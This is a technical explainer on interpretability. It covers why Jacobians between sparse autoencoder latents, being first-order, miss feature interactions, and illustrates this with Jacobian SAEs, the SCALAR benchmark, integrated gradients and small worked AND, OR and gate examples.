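# Limits of first-order Jacobian measures for capturing nonlinear feature interactions

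## What an interaction between features is

A Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives of a function with several inputs and outputs. Each entry is the slope of one output with respect to one input at one point. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained neural networks compute internally, use Jacobians to measure how strongly the features in one layer affect the features in the next. Features can interact, so that the effect of one depends on the value of another. The Jacobian at a single point doesn't capture this dependence because it is a first-order measure, meaning it uses only first derivatives.

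### Features, latents and the MLP

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. In a language model, each token (a word or piece of a word) has a vector of activations at every layer. A feature is a direction in the space of those vectors, or a single unit, that a researcher treats as one variable of the computation. For example, a feature might be a direction along which the activations grow when the text is in French.

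Single units often make poor variables, because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore take their candidate features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained encoder and decoder that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, write the two halves as

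s = φ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec s + b_dec

Here x is the vector of activations, s is its sparse code, whose entries are called latents, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The function φ is a nonlinearity such as the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Training brings x̂ closer to x while keeping most latents at zero, either by penalizing their size or by keeping only the k largest. Each latent corresponds to one column of W_dec, and increasing the latent moves the reconstruction along that column. The network itself may not use these variables. For example, Farnik and colleagues think feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept is inactive on cases covered by a more specific latent, is unlikely to be part of the model's own computation.

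The MLP is the feed-forward block of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models:

y = W₂ φ(W₁ x + b₁) + b₂

The first matrix gives each hidden neuron a weighted sum of everything in x, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, and the second matrix adds up the results. With one SAE on x and another on y, a researcher can decode the input latents, run the MLP, and encode the result, which gives a function from input latents to output latents. Researchers hope to draw that function as a graph with few edges, where an edge means that an output latent depends on an input latent. Farnik and colleagues, who train pairs of SAEs to make the Jacobian between them sparse, compare understanding such a function to reading code, where a Python function with five arguments is manageable but one with 32,000 is nearly impossible to reason about.

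Even a correct list of a function's arguments doesn't determine how the function combines them. A function of two arguments might return their sum, their product, or 1 only when both are on.

### The Jacobian and the first-order approximation

Write f for the function from input features to output features. The entry of its Jacobian J(x) in row k and column i is ∂fₖ/∂xᵢ, the slope of output k for input feature i at the point x. Its main use is to predict what a small change δ in the inputs will do:

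f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x) δ

For a single output and two features, the first-order Taylor approximation of the change in f is (slope for feature 1) × δ₁ + (slope for feature 2) × δ₂. For any f, each feature contributes a separate term and the terms add, so the approximation cannot contain an interaction, even when f consists entirely of one.

The next terms in the Taylor expansion, again for two features, are

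½ f₁₁ δ₁² + f₁₂ δ₁δ₂ + ½ f₂₂ δ₂²

where f₁₁ and f₂₂ are the ordinary second derivatives and f₁₂ = ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ is the mixed second derivative: the rate at which the slope for feature 1 changes as feature 2 changes.

In the made-up example f = x₁x₂, the output at (3, 2) is 6 and the slopes are 2 and 3. If both features rise by 0.1, the first-order prediction is 6.5 and the true value is 6.51, which is close enough for most purposes. If both rise by 2, the prediction is 16 and the true value is 20. The difference of 4 is δ₁δ₂, the product of the two changes. Moving only one feature by 2 produces no error, so a check that moves one feature at a time would not reveal the problem.

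### Additivity, and what breaks it

Statisticians worked out the definition long before anyone applied it to SAE latents. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, define an interaction between two variables as the case where the change in the output from changing one of them depends on the value of the other. If features i and j do not interact, f splits into two pieces:

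f(x) = g(x without xᵢ) + h(x without xⱼ)

Both pieces may depend on all the remaining features in any way. *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees* (Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues, 2008) gives the example sin(x₁ + x₂) + x₁x₃. Features 1 and 2 interact, as do 1 and 3, but 2 and 3 do not, because the sine term leaves out x₃ and the product leaves out x₂. When a feature interacts with no other feature, f is additive in it, and a single curve describes its whole effect.

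For a smooth function, the split exists exactly when ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ is zero everywhere. One direction takes a line. Differentiating the split with respect to xᵢ removes g, which does not contain xᵢ, and leaves the slope of h, which does not contain xⱼ; differentiating that with respect to xⱼ gives zero. For the other direction, suppose the mixed derivative is zero everywhere. Then the slope for feature i is the same at every value of xⱼ. Start from some fixed reference value of xᵢ and add up the slope on the way to its actual value. The starting output does not depend on xᵢ, and the accumulated change does not depend on xⱼ, so those are the two pieces. (The argument assumes that the features can take their values in any combination.)

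Two features have no interaction only if their mixed derivative is zero at every input, because a mixed derivative at one input is as local as a slope at one input. In x₁x₂x₃, for example, the mixed derivative for features 1 and 2 is x₃, which is zero on every input where feature 3 is off. Friedman and Popescu's condition uses the average over inputs of the squared mixed derivative, which is positive if the two features interact on any appreciable share of inputs. Squaring keeps positive and negative values from cancelling.

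Interactions also differ in order, which is the number of features they involve. The same product has a three-way interaction because its three features have a joint effect that no sum of two-feature functions can reproduce. By contrast, Sorokina and colleagues note that x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ has an interaction in every pair but no three-way interaction. Friedman (2024), in *Function Trees*, warns that an unnoticed higher-order interaction can mislead someone studying the lower-order ones, because their form then changes with variables outside the analysis.

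Smoothness matters too, because many networks use ReLUs. Take ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its slopes are constant on either side of the line x₁ = x₂ and its mixed derivative is zero at every point off that line, yet feature 2 plainly affects how much feature 1 counts. A version of the test that needs no derivatives handles this case. Choose two values for each feature, a and a′ for the first and b and b′ for the second, and compute

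f(a′, b′) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a, b)

with everything else held fixed. Khoo, Low and Bressan (2023), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Additive Separability Tests for Physics-Informed Machine Learning*, describe this as the finite-difference counterpart of the mixed derivative. The function is additive across the two features if the result is zero for every choice of the four values. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with each feature at 0 or 1, the result is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1.

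When features are either on or off, there is only one such rectangle for each setting of the other features. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang et al., 2020) uses this discrete version and counts a pair as interacting if the difference is nonzero for at least one setting of the other features. Interaction indices, which assign a number to the joint effect of a set of features, build on the same kind of arithmetic.

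### Curvature in one feature is something else

A function can be nonlinear without any interaction between its features. The slope of x₁² is six times as large at x₁ = 3 as at x₁ = 0.5, but it doesn't depend on any other feature, so there is no interaction. In x₁x₂, all of the nonlinearity is interaction, because the function is linear in each feature when the other is held fixed. Berrington de González and Cox (2007) make the same point in *Interpretation of interaction* about the second-order terms x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², of which only x₁x₂ represents interaction.

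A Jacobian that varies from input to input does not by itself show that features interact. If the slope for a feature is 0.1 on one sentence and 2 on another, then f is not linear in that feature with a fixed slope. The cause could be another feature, or the feature's own value, which has probably changed between the sentences as well. The Morris method, an older screening technique for simulation models, has the same ambiguity. It measures the effect of changing one input at many random points, and Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, explain that a wide spread in those effects marks an input that interacts with others or has a nonlinear effect. To tell the two apart, one has to hold the feature at the same value and change a different one.

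Sorokina and colleagues stress that interaction in this sense has nothing to do with correlation. The effects of two latents may simply add even if the latents always fire together, and may multiply even if they fire independently.

### Three questions that a single slope does not settle

People who say that one feature "affects" another may mean that it matters on this input, that it matters on some input, or that its effect depends on a particular other feature. The table uses invented functions and the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0.

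| f | Slope for x₁ at this input | Change in f when x₁ goes from 0 to 1 and x₂ stays at 0 | Does x₁ matter on any input? | Mixed second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| x₁² | 0 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| x₁x₂ | 0 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |

The slope is zero for the first three functions, but x₁ plays a different role in each. In the first, x₁ never affects the output. In x₁², a large enough change to x₁ noticeably affects the output on this input. In x₁x₂, changing x₁ has no effect on this input, however large the change, but would have one if x₂ were on. The last two functions both have a slope of 1, but x₂ changes the slope in only one of them. So a Jacobian at one input, which Farnik and colleagues call "a local measure", shows only whether a small change to the feature matters on that input.

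Kucherenko and Iooss survey measures that average the squared slope over the whole range of inputs, which helps show whether a feature matters on any input rather than only at one chosen point. For a smooth function, an average of zero means that the feature has no effect anywhere in that range. For independent inputs distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, they also give an upper bound on the share of the output's variance that involves feature i, alone or jointly with others. The bound is the average squared slope divided by the product of π² and the total variance. SAE latents are neither uniform nor independent, so this bound does not directly apply to them.

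The average still combines a feature's own effect with its interactions. For x₁ + x₁x₂, the measure for x₁ is the average of (1 + x₂)², a single number that includes both. Roustant, Fruth and colleagues (2014) therefore built separate measures for pairs of features from second-order derivatives in *Crossed-derivative based sensitivity measures for interaction screening*.

### Where an MLP's interactions come from

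The two matrices in an MLP only take weighted sums, which are additive, so all the interaction comes from φ. Although φ acts on each neuron separately, it can make features interact because its input is already a mixture of them. A neuron that computes φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b) has the mixed second derivative w₁w₂φ″, where φ″ is the curvature of φ at the neuron's current input. The features x₁ and x₂ therefore interact at that input when w₁, w₂ and φ″ are all nonzero.

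However, two features can feed into the same neurons without interacting in the output. Suppose that φ squares its input and that two neurons receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. If the output adds them, the result is 2x₁² + 2x₂², which contains no interaction. If it subtracts the second from the first, the result is 4x₁x₂, which is purely an interaction. Friedman and Popescu similarly observe that in models built from if-then rules, several rules involving the same two variables can cancel each other's interactions, so one has to analyse the full predictive equation.

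### Interaction depends on the scale and on the features

Whether two features interact can depend on the scale of the output. For positive numbers, log(x₁x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂, so taking the logarithm of x₁x₂ removes the interaction, even though it loses no information. Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, shows this with 1,000 simulated data points in which log y is a sum of two variables plus noise. A regression on log y gives an interaction coefficient of −0.018, indistinguishable from zero, while a regression on y gives a significant interaction.

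Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects add, and they give an example where the choice of scale changes the conclusion. In a study of lung cancer, smoking alone multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos exposure alone by 10.2, and the two together by 43.1. The joint figure would be about 221 if the effects multiplied and 30.9 if they added. The two exposures therefore have a strong negative interaction on a log scale, but a slight positive one on the plain risk scale, which was not statistically significant.

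If one factor reverses the direction of another's effect, the interaction remains under any rescaling that preserves order. The same review cites a form of hormone therapy associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight (a relative risk of 1.54) and a lower risk in obese women (0.67). The equivalent in a network would be a feature that raises an output when a second feature is off and lowers it when the second is on.

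Whether two features interact can depend on which quantity in the network is measured, so a claim that they interact is incomplete unless it names that quantity. Suppose a model decides between two options, its score for one of them (the logit) starts at −4, and each of two features adds 2. The features do not interact in the logit, because their effects add. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.02 with neither feature, 0.12 with only one and 0.50 with both, so the pair contributes 0.28 beyond the sum of the separate effects. Similarly, the input to an SAE latent can be a plain sum of two features while the latent's value after the ReLU is not.

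Interaction also depends on which directions count as the features. In the squaring example above, x₁x₂ equals a quarter of (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)². Someone who took x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ as the two features would find curvature in each but no interaction between them. Berrington de González and Cox see no general reason to expect a quadratic function to separate along the axes someone has chosen. Two SAEs with different dictionaries can therefore yield different interactions for the same MLP, without either measurement being wrong.

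## Computing the Jacobian between the features of two layers

To compute a Jacobian between features, a researcher picks two layers, a set of features at each, and a function that maps the first set to the second. The function's partial derivatives form one matrix per token. To describe the network beyond a single token, the researcher also needs a way to combine the matrices over many inputs. All of these choices affect the numbers, and published methods differ on most of them.

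### The function between two sets of latents

Farnik and colleagues take the input and output of a single MLP as the two layers, with an SAE on each. Their SAEs are of the TopK kind, which keeps only the k largest latents on each token. The function from input latents to output latents is

f_s = e_y ∘ f ∘ d_x ∘ τ_k

From right to left, these are the TopK step, the first SAE's decoder, the MLP, and the second SAE's encoder, which ends with its own TopK step.

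The first step, τ_k, changes the derivatives even though it leaves the input's values alone, since the input already has at most k nonzero latents. Without τ_k, the slope for an inactive latent would usually be nonzero, because raising that latent slightly above zero would move the decoded vector along its decoder column. τ_k makes this slope exactly zero, because a slight rise doesn't get the latent into the top k. Farnik and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the SAE could never produce a code with more than k active latents. To find out what an absent feature would do if it appeared, one would leave τ_k out.

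The slopes also depend somewhat on whether the MLP receives the real activations x or the reconstruction x̂, because the two inputs put the hidden neurons at different points on their nonlinearity. The definition of f_s uses x̂, but Farnik and colleagues used x during training so that changes to the first SAE would not alter the second SAE's training data.

Slopes also depend on the scale of the latents. Halving an output latent and doubling its decoder column leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves every slope into that latent. Keeping all decoder columns at length 1, as Farnik and colleagues do, prevents this rescaling.

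### Training SAEs for a sparse Jacobian

A Jacobian SAE (JSAE) is one of a pair of SAEs trained to have few large slopes between them. The loss is

L = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

The first two terms are the mean squared reconstruction errors at the MLP's input and output. The last is an L1 penalty, which penalizes absolute values. At most k² entries of J can be nonzero, so dividing by k² makes the term λ times the average absolute slope among them. The L1 penalty pushes small slopes towards zero as strongly as large ones, whereas a squared penalty would barely affect slopes that are already small. With λ = 0, the method trains two ordinary SAEs.

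Farnik and colleagues trained JSAEs with k = 32 on the 70, 160 and 410 million parameter models in Pythia, a family of open language models. For the largest model, each SAE had 65,536 latents, so the Jacobian for one token has about 4.3 billion entries. At most 32 × 32 = 1,024 of them, or about 2.4 in ten million, can be nonzero. The same limit holds for ordinary TopK SAEs, so a comparison between the two methods has to focus on the entries that can be nonzero.

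The method doesn't produce exact zeros inside that block, so Farnik and colleagues count the entries whose absolute value exceeds a threshold such as 0.01. JSAEs have far fewer such entries than ordinary SAEs. Shrinking every slope by the same factor would also lower this count without making the Jacobian any sparser. To check for this, they flattened the Jacobian into a vector and computed several norms. The norms that reflect all the entries fell, while those that mostly reflect the few largest stayed roughly the same, so most of the change was in how the slopes were distributed.

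The penalty reduces reconstruction quality somewhat. Farnik and colleagues found a good compromise near λ = 0.5 for the 410-million-parameter model and near λ = 1 for the smallest model. At these values, the Jacobian was much sparser and the language model's loss was only slightly worse. At higher values, their quality measures got worse, almost entirely because of the output SAE, and they do not explain why. Automated interpretability scores for the latents were about the same as for ordinary SAEs.

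One of the strongest connections in the largest model shows what an entry means. Both latents fire on tokens such as "didn" and "isn", just before the "'t" of a negative contraction. In the twelve examples with the largest slopes, these ranged from 0.389 to 0.399, so a small increase in the input latent raises the output latent by about 0.4 times as much.

### The closed form

The chain rule turns each step of f_s into a matrix. For the k active latents on each side, the product is

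J = (W_enc W₂) φ′(z) (W₁ W_dec)

W_dec holds the decoder columns of the active input latents, and W_enc holds the encoder rows of the active output latents. W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's two weight matrices. The input to the hidden neurons is z = W₁x̂ + b₁, and φ′(z) is a diagonal matrix of each neuron's slope at that input. The biases affect J only through z. The weights are fixed after training, so J varies between tokens only because different latents are active and the neurons have different slopes.

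In a made-up example, two ReLU neurons receive s₁ − s₂ and s₂ − s₁, where s₁ and s₂ are active input latents. The output latent is 3 times the first neuron's output plus 5 times the second's. At s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the first neuron receives 1 and has a slope of 1, while the second receives −1 and has a slope of 0. The output latent's slopes are therefore 3 for s₁ and −3 for s₂. At s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2, the first neuron has a slope of 0 and the second has a slope of 1, so the output latent's slopes are −5 for s₁ and 5 for s₂.

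Restricting the Jacobian to active latents and computing it in closed form both save a lot of computation. With 32,000 latents on each side, the full Jacobian for a batch of 1,000 tokens would have about a trillion entries. Farnik and colleagues estimate that the restriction reduces this by six orders of magnitude. The closed form then needs only three matrix multiplications and some elementwise operations, whereas automatic differentiation would need k backward passes. On the smallest Pythia model, training a pair of JSAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for a single ordinary SAE. Two ordinary SAEs would take about 66 minutes, so the Jacobian penalty adds less than a tenth to the training time. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026), which builds a theory on the same kind of penalty, recommends both savings for large models.

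### Gated MLPs and whole transformer blocks

The closed form above is for the MLP design in GPT-2 and Pythia. According to *ExpertWeaver* (2026), most current high-performance language models instead use gated MLPs, which multiply two projections of the input:

y = W_down (Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here ⊙ is elementwise multiplication and Swish is a smooth relative of the ReLU. Farnik and colleagues did not cover this design but expected the extension to be fairly easy. The product rule does give a closed form. With g = W_gate x̂ and u = W_up x̂,

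J = W_enc W_down [diag(u ⊙ Swish′(g)) W_gate + diag(Swish(g)) W_up] W_dec

where diag places a vector on the diagonal of a matrix. The first term is the effect of a latent through the gate, and the second is its effect through the signal that the gate multiplies. In an ordinary MLP, each neuron scales what passes through it by a slope that is roughly between 0 and 1. In a gated MLP, the scaling factors include u and Swish(g), which are activations and can be much larger. Because the two sides multiply, a feature on one side can interact with a feature on the other even where Swish is nearly straight.

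An MLP in a transformer also has a normalization step before it and a skip connection around it, which adds the block's input to its output. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, extended the closed form to include both:

J = W_enc (I + W₂ φ′(z) W₁ h′(x̂)) W_dec

The identity matrix I comes from the skip connection, and h′ contains the derivatives of the normalization. In LayerNorm, the usual normalization, every output entry depends on every input entry, so the calculation would take too much compute during training. Fillingham and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their model to use a replacement that acts on each entry separately.

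Attention is a bigger obstacle because it lets the output at one token depend on other tokens. A full Jacobian then needs an entry for every combination of two positions and two activation dimensions. The JSAE paper estimates that storing it for GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, would take 2.25 terabytes. This memory requirement prevented training JSAEs across whole transformer blocks.

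Measuring the derivatives between features across a transformer block is much easier than training on them. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured them for existing SAEs on the residual stream, the vector that each block adds to. Li held the other token positions fixed and ran one Jacobian-vector product for each active latent in the earlier layer. Each product gives the derivative of the block's output along one direction without building the full Jacobian.

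Li also differentiated the later encoder's scores before its TopK step, so the result covers latents that TopK had not selected. These latents matter because zeroing a single latent in the earlier layer changed the later layer's selection in 74% to 89% of cases across five public pairs of TopK SAEs. A Jacobian restricted to the originally active latents misses any latent that TopK newly selects. For one pair on the smallest Pythia model, the usual prediction, which keeps the original selection, had a median error of 0.739 relative to the size of the true change in the latents. Adding the predicted changes to all the scores and applying TopK again reduced the error to 0.121.

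However, although selecting again predicted the latents better than keeping the original selection, it predicted the effect on subject–verb agreement less accurately when Li wrote the predicted latents back into the model. Li attributes this to the latents that enter or leave the selection, which decode into a larger change in activations than the model itself makes. Some of what a Jacobian between TopK latents misses is therefore a product of the SAE's cutoff. Rerunning the model was also faster than predicting with selection at the numbers of interventions Li timed, so the derivatives did not save time.

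### Averaging slopes over inputs

A slope that varies between tokens can be reduced to one number in several ways. The table shows four invented pairs of latents over 100 tokens. The root mean square is the square root of the average squared slope.

| Slopes over 100 tokens | Signed mean | Mean absolute value | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every token | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 on 10 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
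| 0.1 on 50 tokens, −0.1 on 50 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 on 5 tokens, −1 on 5, 0 on the rest | 0 | 0.1 | 0.32 |

The signed mean can hide a connection completely, because positive and negative slopes cancel. The mean absolute value avoids this cancellation but is the same for all four pairs, so it doesn't show the direction of the effect or whether the effect is weak and common or strong and rare. Squaring the slopes gives more weight to strong, rare ones, but it also hides the direction, and a few extreme tokens can determine the result.

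In the worked example above, the slope for s₁ was 3 on one input and −5 on the other. The signed mean is −1, which isn't close to either slope. The mean absolute value is 4 and the root mean square is about 4.1. None of the three shows that the slope depends on which latent is larger. Detecting this dependence requires keeping the slope for each input and comparing it with the values of the other latents.

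The average also depends on which tokens it covers. If it covers only tokens with a nonzero slope, the second pair in the table has a mean of 1 instead of 0.1. Farnik and colleagues average this way in their statistics for pairs of latents, which they computed on the first 10,000 documents of a web-text dataset. The median pair had a nonzero slope on only three tokens in the smallest model, two in the middle one and six in the largest, so any average for a typical pair would rest on very few tokens. The mean counts were between 63 and 179, so a small number of pairs occur very often.

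The same statistics show roughly how often signs cancel. If slopes often changed sign within a pair, the pair's signed mean would be much smaller in magnitude than its mean absolute value. The published means and standard deviations give the average square of each quantity across pairs. Depending on the model, the average square of the signed mean is 91% to 96% of the average square of the mean absolute value. Most pairs therefore seem to keep their sign, although this is weak evidence for rare pairs, since a pair that occurs on only one token cannot change sign.

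A slope also doesn't reflect how active the input latent is. A slope of 0.4 matters more for a latent that usually reaches 20 than for one that stays near 0.5. Some methods therefore score connections with integrated gradients, which multiply the input latent's change from a baseline by the average slope over that change.

### Choosing features to fit the Jacobian

A year before JSAEs, *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) used Jacobians to choose the features. Its method, LIB, assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, and looks for them with two linear transformations instead of training a dictionary.

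The first transformation whitens the activations. It centres them, rotates them onto their principal components (uncorrelated directions ordered by variance), drops directions with almost no variance, and rescales the others to a variance of 1. A step of length 1 in any remaining direction is then one standard deviation.

The second transformation uses the Jacobian J(x) from the current layer to the features of the next layer, computed for every input x. Stacking these matrices on top of each other gives one tall matrix, and LIB rotates the activations to its right singular vectors. These are the eigenvectors of

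Σₓ J(x)ᵀ J(x)

The first singular direction is the one in which a small step of fixed length changes the next layer most, measured by the squared change summed over the data. Because the changes are squared, a slope of 3 on one input and −3 on another do not cancel. LIB drops directions that hardly affect the next layer and scales the rest by their singular values. It starts at the last layer and works backwards, because computing each layer's Jacobian requires the next layer's features. Bushnaq and colleagues note that this rotation gives the sparsest connections for a single input, but they have not proved that it does so for a whole dataset.

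They scored each connection by the root mean square of its integrated gradients to avoid cancellation, and then removed as many connections as they could without hurting performance. They did the same with plain principal components for comparison. LIB needed fewer connections than principal components across the attention layer in all five small transformers trained on addition modulo 113, but across the MLP in only three. The results were clearer for small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of animals and vehicles. LIB needed fewer connections in every layer of all five networks, and in one of them 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough. It also isolated a single direction that separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the full network did.

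On GPT-2 Small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80% to 95% of the connections with either set of features before the loss rose by 0.1. LIB allowed slightly more removals, but the results were noisy and its features were no easier to interpret. Its gain in sparsity was more consistent on a much smaller language model. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that LIB was not useful for large language models in its existing form. They suspected that it was wrong to assume there are no more features than dimensions, an assumption that SAEs drop.

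### Testing connections by removing them

Fillingham and colleagues built SCALAR, a benchmark that measures how closely a network's predictions match the original model's when only the strongest connections between the latents of two SAEs remain. It scores each connection by the root mean square of its integrated gradients, keeps the top n, and cuts the rest. To cut connections into an output latent, it sets the corresponding input latents to zero, runs the part of the network between the two SAEs, and records only that output latent. It repeats this for every output latent, since each may have a different set of connections. It then computes the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and those of the original model. The absolute score is the area under the curve of KL divergence against n, and lower is better. The relative score divides this area by the number of possible connections.

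SCALAR recomputes each output latent through the real network, so the damage it measures includes joint effects that a sum of slopes would miss. Its ranking of connections accounts for these effects less reliably. A connection that matters only in a rare combination may get a low score, and SCALAR would then cut it early.

The benchmark covers ordinary TopK SAEs, JSAEs and a new design, the Staircase SAE, in which each layer's SAE reuses the dictionaries of earlier layers and adds some latents of its own. The main tests used a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. The table gives Fillingham and colleagues' totals across the transformer's layers, relative to TopK SAEs.

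| SAE type and location | Absolute score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| JSAE, across the MLP | 8.5% lower | 8.5% lower |
| Staircase, across the MLP with its skip connection | 19.2% lower | 59.7% lower |
| Staircase, across a whole transformer block | 29.5% higher | 63.2% lower |

The JSAE figure doesn't match the scores for individual layers in the same paper. The best JSAE scores for each layer add up to a total only about 1.2% below the TopK total. JSAEs were better than TopK in the two middle layers and worse in the first and last, even though Fillingham and colleagues chose λ separately for each layer to get the lowest score.

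This small gain partly reflects how SCALAR calculates the area. There are 262,144 possible connections between two of the TopK SAEs, so half the width of the curve covers networks that keep more than 131,072 of them. In that range, much of the remaining KL divergence may be the SAEs' reconstruction error. Fillingham and colleagues also report a version of the score that largely removes this error by comparing each reduced network with the network containing both SAEs and all their connections. In the third layer, raising λ from 0 to 0.01 reduced this score from 103,000 to 9,500, while the main score rose from 157,000 to 403,000. The penalty made the connections there much sparser, but the SAEs reproduced the original network less well.

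Most of Staircase SAEs' gain in the relative score comes from dividing by the number of possible connections. Across the last transformer block, a Staircase pair has 20 times as many possible connections as a TopK pair. Its absolute score is more than twice as high, but the division turns this into an 89% improvement in the relative score. Fillingham and colleagues warn that adding inactive features can inflate relative sparsity, and that absolute sparsity can favour small, densely connected dictionaries. The absolute score is more useful to someone reading the resulting graph, because unused connections don't make the remaining ones easier to follow. On GPT-2 Small, Staircase SAEs improved the relative score by 38.7%, and people in a blinded comparison preferred individual Staircase and TopK features about equally often.

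## Recognising what a Jacobian gets wrong: conjunctions, redundancy and gates

A slope describes the effect of a small change, but researchers often use it to predict the effect of a large one, such as removing a feature. Ablation measures that effect directly by setting the feature to a reference value, called its baseline, and recomputing the output. For an SAE latent, the baseline is usually zero, the latent's value on most inputs. The first-order prediction of the effect is the slope times the feature's distance from the baseline. A few functions simple enough to work out by hand show when and why this prediction fails.

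### Three small functions

These functions are made up for illustration. Each has two inputs that are either 0 or 1, with 0 as the baseline.

- AND unit: ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)
- OR unit: ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- Gate: x₁x₂

The AND unit is a single neuron whose bias keeps it at zero unless both inputs are on. The OR unit needs two neurons. One rises with the sum of the inputs, and once the sum passes 1, the other cancels any further rise. The table compares the predicted and actual effects of ablation, with a plain sum in the last row.

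| Function | Input | Output | Slopes | Cost of removing x₁ (predicted, actual) | Cost of removing both (predicted, actual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND unit | (1, 0) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| AND unit | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 | 2, 0.5 |
| OR unit | (1, 1) | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Gate | (1, 0) | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Gate | (1, 1) | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

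With one input on, the AND unit's neuron receives −0.5 and both slopes are 0, so the Jacobian shows no connection, but turning on the other input raises the output to 0.5. With both on, the neuron receives 0.5 and both slopes are 1. Removing either input then lowers the output by only 0.5, not the predicted 1, because the output stops falling at zero. The size of this error depends on the bias. If the bias were −1, removing one input would lower the output by exactly the predicted 1, but the predicted drop for removing both would still be twice the true one. The second derivatives are also zero at all of these points, so they would not reveal the conjunction either.

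The Jacobian's error on the OR unit is harder to detect. With both inputs on, the slopes are 0 and removing either input leaves the output unchanged, so ablating one feature at a time would seem to confirm the Jacobian. Only removing both shows that the output depends on them. With just one input on, the sum is exactly at the point where the output stops rising. Automatic differentiation usually takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be 0, which here gives both inputs a slope of 1 and wrongly predicts that adding the second would raise the output.

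In the gate, the slope for x₁ is the value of x₂, so it indicates whether the gate is open and nothing about x₁ itself. The average slope over a dataset is the average of x₂, so a feature behind a gate that rarely opens gets a low score even if it determines the output whenever the gate is open.

At (1, 1), the AND unit, the gate and the plain sum all have a slope of 1 for each input. But when x₂ turns on with x₁ held fixed, the slope for x₁ rises in the AND unit and the gate, falls in the OR unit, and stays the same in the sum.

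### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated gradients replace the slope at one point with an average over many. Choose a baseline b, move all the features from b to their actual values x along a straight line, and average the slope for feature i over the whole path. The attribution for feature i is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(b). At each point on the line, f changes at a rate equal to the sum of every feature's slope times its total change, and adding up that rate along the line gives the total change in f.

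With both inputs on and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients average each slope of the AND unit along the points (α, α), where the neuron receives 2α − 1.5. This is negative until α reaches 0.75, so each slope is 0 for the first three quarters of the path and 1 for the last quarter. Each input gets 0.25, and the total is 0.5, which is the unit's output. In the OR unit, each slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the redundant inputs each get 0.5, even though their slopes at (1, 1) are 0.

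However, the attributions don't show how the inputs combine. In the gate, each slope equals α, which averages to 0.5, so both inputs again get 0.5. The function (x₁ + x₂)/2 also gives them 0.5 each. All three functions therefore have identical attributions, even though removing one input lowers the output by 1 in the gate, 0 in the OR unit and 0.5 in the plain average. Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order of adding the features, also give 0.25 to each input of the AND unit.

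The choice of baseline matters as much as the averaging. If the baseline is (0, 1), only x₁ changes, and it gets the full 0.5 in the AND unit but 0 in the OR unit. When only one feature changes, its integrated gradient equals the effect of ablating it, and so fails to detect redundancy just as ablation does.

### Biases can make the average local again

When integrated gradients are applied to one layer at a time with a baseline of all zeros, they leave part of the output unassigned, because the layer's biases produce an output even when its inputs are zero. Bushnaq and colleagues, who use integrated gradients to score connections in the Local Interaction Basis, avoid this by adding an input activation that equals 1 for every input and has the old biases as its weights. Along the path from the baseline, this activation rises from 0 to 1 while the others move from 0 to their actual values.

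The AND unit then becomes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5x₀), with x₀ = 1 on every real input. At a point α along the path, the neuron receives α + α − 1.5α = 0.5α, which is positive for every α above 0, so the neuron is on for the whole path and its slopes never change. The attributions are 1 each for x₁ and x₂ and −1.5 for the bias. They add up to 0.5 as they should, but the two 1s are just the slopes at the actual input.

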